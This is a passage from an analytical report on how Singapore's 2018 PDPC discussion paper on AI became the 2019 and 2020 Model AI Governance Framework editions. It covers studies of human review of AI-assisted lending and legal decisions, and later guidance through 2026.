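The evidence for that is mixed, and the study closest to the lender's situation is discouraging. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked without AI, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic"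 AI that favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a lending game for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a bias against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality. Participants discriminated when using the generic AI even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to do so. The AI was also explainable in a fairly strong sense, because the screen showed how much an applicant's gender had raised or lowered the grade.

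However, participants did not always follow the AI. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that people partly override AI to suit their own preferences. The experiment simplified lending, with six facts about each applicant and no interview, but a reviewer who shares the network's bias against group B would be a poor safeguard in a real bank too.

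Reviewers do better when they can check an AI's answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases in which the court had ruled without hearing from the debtor. They checked legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. For half the reviews, an AI recommended an answer and quoted the relevant documents. With the AI, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, and reviewing each requirement took about a quarter less time. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

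The lender's employee has no such document to consult, because nothing in an application file proves that the applicant will repay. She may also have less time than the students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Court staff in Los Angeles average about four minutes. In a sample of more than 90 requests from creditors, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out judgment, and the court had rejected none of the six.

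Even a good reviewer might not remove the unfairness. If the lender's employee checked all the refusals and reversed half of the wrong ones in each group, the error rates would fall to 1% for group A and 3% for group B. That would help 200 people, but group B's error rate would still be three times group A's.

The way a company organises the review also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They corrected fewer errors when a correction meant extra work, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. So if a lender makes employees write a justification only when they overrule the network, they will probably agree with it more often. In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer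 decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, which the PDPC's paper does not give.

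## How the paper became the 2019 Model AI Governance Framework

The PDPC reworked the discussion paper into the Model Framework in less than eight months. The rewrite dealt with some problems in the lending example, such as the lack of a named test for bias, but made a few others worse.

### From June 2018 to January 2019

The Monetary Authority finished its own document first, publishing 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency on 12 November 2018 for financial firms that use AI and data analytics. Its committee was already at work when the PDPC's paper came out and, according to IMDA, planned to use the paper. V.K. Rajah, the Advisory Council's chairman, was also the committee's special adviser, according to OpenGov Asia.

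The committee very probably read the paper, but it is harder to establish what the committee took from it. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018), a copy of the official announcement, credits the committee, along with comments from financial institutions, industry associations, technology firms and academics, but does not mention the PDPC's paper.

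Several of the principles resemble the paper's consumer measures. Firms should tell people that they use AI, explain decisions on request and offer a way to appeal. Others go further than the PDPC did. According to the list in PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify it, and a firm is accountable for models it buys as well as those it builds. The lender would therefore have to justify an error rate three times as high for group B as for group A, and it could not simply blame the developer. But PwC pointed out that the principles set no criteria for "justified", so each firm would have to write its own.

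The Advisory Council first met on 30 November (Scoop, *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Council on AI and Data*). According to IMDA's *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council*, members discussed the paper, made many suggestions and asked for wider consultation. IMDA was by now calling the text a "draft model framework" rather than a "preliminary analysis", the term used in June. IMDA did not list the suggestions, so it is impossible to tell which later changes came from the Council.

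Iswaran released the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, less than eight weeks after that meeting. In his foreword, he described it as "adapted from" the PDPC's paper. Remolina and Seah count the period since June as a six-month consultation. The PDPC opened another consultation with the release, inviting companies in *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) to try the measures and comment by 30 June. Contributors to the new text included DBS, OCBC, Standard Chartered and the insurer AIG, so the businesses missing from the 2018 acknowledgements had begun to take part.

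IMDA said that the paper had identified areas for companies to consider, while the Model Framework gave them measures to implement. This distinction is broadly fair, although many of the measures were already in the paper.

### What stayed and what moved

The PDPC kept the two principles, the voluntary status, the accountability-based approach, the three degrees of human involvement and the harm matrix, and still declined to deal with legal liability. In the 2019 edition, it lowered expectations slightly by writing that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are "impossible to attain", though companies should strive for them. It moved the exception for harm "weighed against the greater good" from the principles to a glossary of ethical values that companies may borrow from. It also dropped the footnote that had counted psychological, emotional and economic harm, and wrote instead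 that the definition of harm depends on context.

The four stages became four areas, in a different order:

1. Internal governance, which covers responsibilities, risk management and oversight within the company.
2. The degree of human involvement in decisions.
3. Operations, which covers data and models.
4. Relations with customers.

The Model Framework dropped the 2018 paper's first stage, on objectives. It moved that stage's advice on explaining systems and handling data into operations, and its advice on open communication into customer relations. It split the second stage into internal governance and operations. Human involvement moved from last place to second, which fixed the awkward order of the 2018 stages.

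A company still begins this second step with objectives, but they are now commercial. The PDPC's examples are consistent decisions, lower costs and more choice for consumers. The company weighs these objectives against the risks, guided by its own "corporate values". The lender would presumably list faster approvals as its objective, and it would not have to hold values that favour group B.

The PDPC also renamed AI Developers "AI Solution Providers", User Companies "organisations" and consumers "individuals". Despite the new name, the definition of "individuals" covers only people who have bought a company's products or services and people it intends to supply, so it still excludes rejected job applicants.

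The table compares the main changes across the paper and both editions of the Model Framework.

| | Paper, June 2018 | First edition, January 2019 | Second edition, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Last of four stages | Second of four areas | Second of four areas |
| Fallback for a system that can't be explained | Verify that it performs as expected | Document that its results are repeatable | Document that its results are repeatable |
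| Judging data | Veracity scores | Eight factors, no score | Eight factors, no score |
| Algorithm audits | An option for managing risk | In an annex, to answer a regulator | In an annex, for a regulator's forensic investigation |
| Opting out | Consider offering it | Weigh six factors | Weigh six factors, one of them reworded |
| Telling people about AI | "should consider disclosing" | "should provide general information" | "are encouraged to provide general information" |

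### Explanations, tests and audits

In the 2018 paper, the fallback for an unexplainable system was verifiability. The PDPC replaced it with repeatability in 2019 and warned that documenting repeatability "is not an equivalent alternative to explainability". The warning is correct, but repeatability is a weaker fallback than verifiability because it sets no standard that the results must meet.

The PDPC partly made up for this by including a fairness test in the list of practices under repeatability. In counterfactual fairness testing, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. This gave companies a definition of a fair decision, which the discussion paper lacked. For the lender, the test means comparing paired applications, which again misses indirect clues such as addresses.

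Elsewhere in the 2019 edition, the PDPC suggested testing a model on different demographic groups to see whether any are "systematically advantaged or disadvantaged". The lender needs this test, but would still lack repayment figures for the people it refused.

The framework dropped veracity scores, which was probably a small loss because nobody had explained how to calculate one. The PDPC instead listed eight things that affect the quality of data, including accuracy, completeness, age and whether people have edited or labelled it. It also warned that removing attributes from a dataset too early can make bias harder to find, a trade-off the discussion paper had overlooked. For example, a lender that deletes the column recording each applicant's group can no longer compare the groups.

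Algorithm audits, by contrast, became less prominent in 2019. In 2018 the PDPC had presented them as a way a company might manage its own risks, and thought that good ones could increase consumers' trust. The 2019 framework moved them to an annex and described them as something a company, or a supplier helping it, would do in response to a regulator's request. It stressed the cost and warned that most people might not understand the report. A company following this advice would probably not commission an audit until a problem arose. By then, the lender's network could have been rejecting applicants for years.

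### What applicants would notice

The most useful addition for applicants is the counterfactual explanation. In the PDPC's example, an applicant learns that the company would have approved them if their average debt had been 15% lower. Citron and Pasquale had suggested something similar for credit scores, but the PDPC did not cite them for it. An applicant can act on such an explanation without knowing anything about neural networks. But it would not reveal the problem in group B, because each applicant would learn how to meet the approval threshold, not whether the threshold was set correctly.

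The PDPC also suggested explaining a decision by showing the person similar users who "received a different decision". The 2020 edition changed this to similar users who "received a similar decision", and the PDPC did not explain why. The change matters because a rejected loan applicant has grounds for a complaint if she sees that people like her got loans, but seeing only other refusals gives her a reason to accept the decision.

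The PDPC replaced its general encouragement to offer an opt-out with six factors to consider. Two concern the person: how serious the harm could be and whether it is reversible. The other four are the availability of another way to decide, its cost, the inefficiency of running two systems, and technical feasibility. A company that wants to refuse an opt-out will usually find support in this list. The PDPC asked companies that refuse to consider an alternative, such as a review. In 2020, "reversibility of harm" became reversibility of the decision, which is easier to judge but can overlook lasting harm. For example, a lender can reverse a loan refusal in a minute, but the applicant's shop may already have closed for lack of money.

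The first edition also narrowed the range of companies that the PDPC was addressing. The framework is not intended for firms "deploying updated commercial off-the-shelf software packages" that now include AI, although in 2018 the PDPC had specifically told users of off-the-shelf systems to learn about hidden bias and the need for maintenance. It would still cover some firms that buy AI, such as the lender, which chose a network to screen its applicants. But it apparently would not cover a recruiter whose personnel software gains a feature for ranking candidates in its next update, even if the recruiter relies on the rankings just as heavily. A test based on how the software affects people would have covered the recruiter and still, sensibly, spared small firms from convening an ethics board for tools such as spelling checkers.

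### The hospital-billing example

The first edition ends with a case study of UCARE.AI's system for estimating hospital bills. UCARE.AI reported that its estimates were four times as accurate as those from the hospitals' previous system. It also argued that automation would "effectively" remove discrimination by income or insurance cover, but gave no test results to support this. Earlier in the document, the PDPC had warned that virtually no dataset is completely unbiased.

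The example does not quite match the framework it is meant to illustrate. It has a heading on being "Trustworthy and Verifiable" and refers to a need to verify the results of neural networks, which was the PDPC's position in 2018. The company may have been working from an earlier draft. The example also calls the system human-out-of-the-loop but describes a manual override, which the PDPC's new definition of that term rules out.

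### Three definitions of human-over-the-loop

The 2018 definition, with its example of a driver using a navigation system, was hard to tell apart from human-in-the-loop. It also gave the person no role once the system was running.

The 2019 edition fixed the second problem. Its definition "allows humans to adjust parameters during the execution of the algorithm", so the driver can respond to unexpected congestion without programming the route again. But nobody had the job of watching for congestion. The PDPC also made its example less clear in the section on disclosure by pointing out that the driver decides which route to take, which sounds like a human in the loop.

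The 2020 edition gave the person the job that had been missing, "a monitoring or supervisory role" with the ability to take control when something goes wrong, such as a failure of the model. The PDPC also gave human-on-the-loop as an alternative name, which brought back the term that Citron and Pasquale had used. The lender could now apply the category to its loans. The network would decide, and an employee would watch the results and step in if, say, refusals doubled overnight, but she would notice the gap between the groups only if her screen showed results by group.

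Even so, one company example in the same edition uses the older meaning, which is about adjusting a system rather than supervising it. Suade Labs, which sells software for financial regulation, calls its approach to tuning its model human-over-the-loop because some customers prefer false positives and others prefer false negatives.

### What else the second edition changed

The PDPC now said that the choice of how much to involve humans depended on more than the probability and severity of harm. A footnote adds the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible. It gives high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as examples where having a human in the loop would not be feasible. Grab, the ride-hailing company, used similar reasoning. It makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, so no employee could review them,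 and a poor allocation does little harm.

Feasibility is reasonable to consider, but it can conflict with the matrix. A driverless car can cause severe harm, yet it makes decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC advised that a person should be able to take control or, failing that, the system should be able to shut down safely. It gave no equivalent advice for systems that do serious economic harm at high speed. The second edition thanks the Non-Profit Working Group on AI in its acknowledgements but does not include the longer, dedicated discussion of harms and risks that the group had requested.

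Short company examples and a separate compendium replaced the hospital case. One example is pymetrics, which assesses job applicants and tests its models against the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice. The rule requires the selection rate for a protected group to be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If a model selects 50 of 100 men, it must select at least 40 of 100 women. The PDPC presented this clear numerical standard for fairness as one company's practice and did not recommend it to everyone.

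It would not help group B. Even if all 600 applicants who would have defaulted belonged to group B, the lender's network would approve 82% of that group and 98% of group A. Group B's approval rate would be about 84% of group A's, so the lender would pass. The rule compares approval rates and ignores how many refusals were mistakes.

The second edition also words some recommendations less strongly. Companies "should" have channels for feedback and reviews in the 2019 edition, but "are encouraged" to have them in the 2020 edition. Advice on internal governance that began "Organisations should include" now begins "Organisations may wish to consider including". Both editions are voluntary, so the new wording did not change anyone's legal position, but a customer or trade association now has a harder time calling an omission a failure.

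A more important change concerned traceability. The PDPC now divided its technical measures into those essential enough for general use, such as explainability and regular tuning, and more expensive ones for particular features or situations. It put traceability in the second group. Storing every input to a shopping app would be wasteful, and the PDPC advised companies to consider the risk of harm when deciding what to record. But the approach depends on being able to reconstruct decisions, and a company that underestimates the risk will not have the records to do so.

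The second edition did drop one questionable idea. In 2019 the PDPC had written that if an employee reviews an AI recommendation before confirming it, the result is "no different than a non-AI decision", so the person affected has less need for a further review. The PDPC was right to remove this, given how often people in the experiments accepted biased or mistaken recommendations.

### Later guidance

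Documents show that both editions of the Model Framework developed from the discussion paper. Later documents are connected to it mostly by shared vocabulary and approach. PDPC (2021), a set of slides, introduced a testing framework in which companies would check their systems against ethical principles using "objective, verifiable tests". This resembles the discussion paper's idea of verifiability, but improves on it because companies would no longer invent the whole test themselves.

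IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* on 30 May 2024, according to the website Singapore: The Improbable Nation. A framework for AI agents followed in January 2026. *Singapore Launches Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists its four areas as risk assessment, human accountability, technical safeguards and transparency to users, which are similar to the four in the 2019 framework. The agent framework also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which the discussion paper did not address. The 2024 and 2026 frameworks are guidance for organisations, not statutes.

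Unlike the Model Framework, the PDPC's guidelines on personal data explain how a binding law, the PDPA, applies. National Law Review's *Singapore Issues Data Privacy Guidelines for Deterministic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports that the PDPC issued guidelines on AI systems that make recommendations, predictions or decisions on 1 March 2024, after a consultation the previous summer. On 2 June 2026 it published draft guidelines on generative AI for consultation. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore consults on personal data rules for generative AI*, these clarify how the PDPA applies when companies develop and deploy such systems, and when people later make requests about their data. Companies can ignore the Model Framework without breaking any law, but they risk breaching the PDPA if they disregard the guidelines, even though neither set creates a new law.

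Financial guidance has developed separately. On 13 November 2025 the Monetary Authority began consulting on guidelines that set out how it expects the firms it supervises to manage AI risk. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* notes that the Monetary Authority intended the guidelines to complement its 2018 principles, so their documented link is to those principles rather than to the PDPC's paper.
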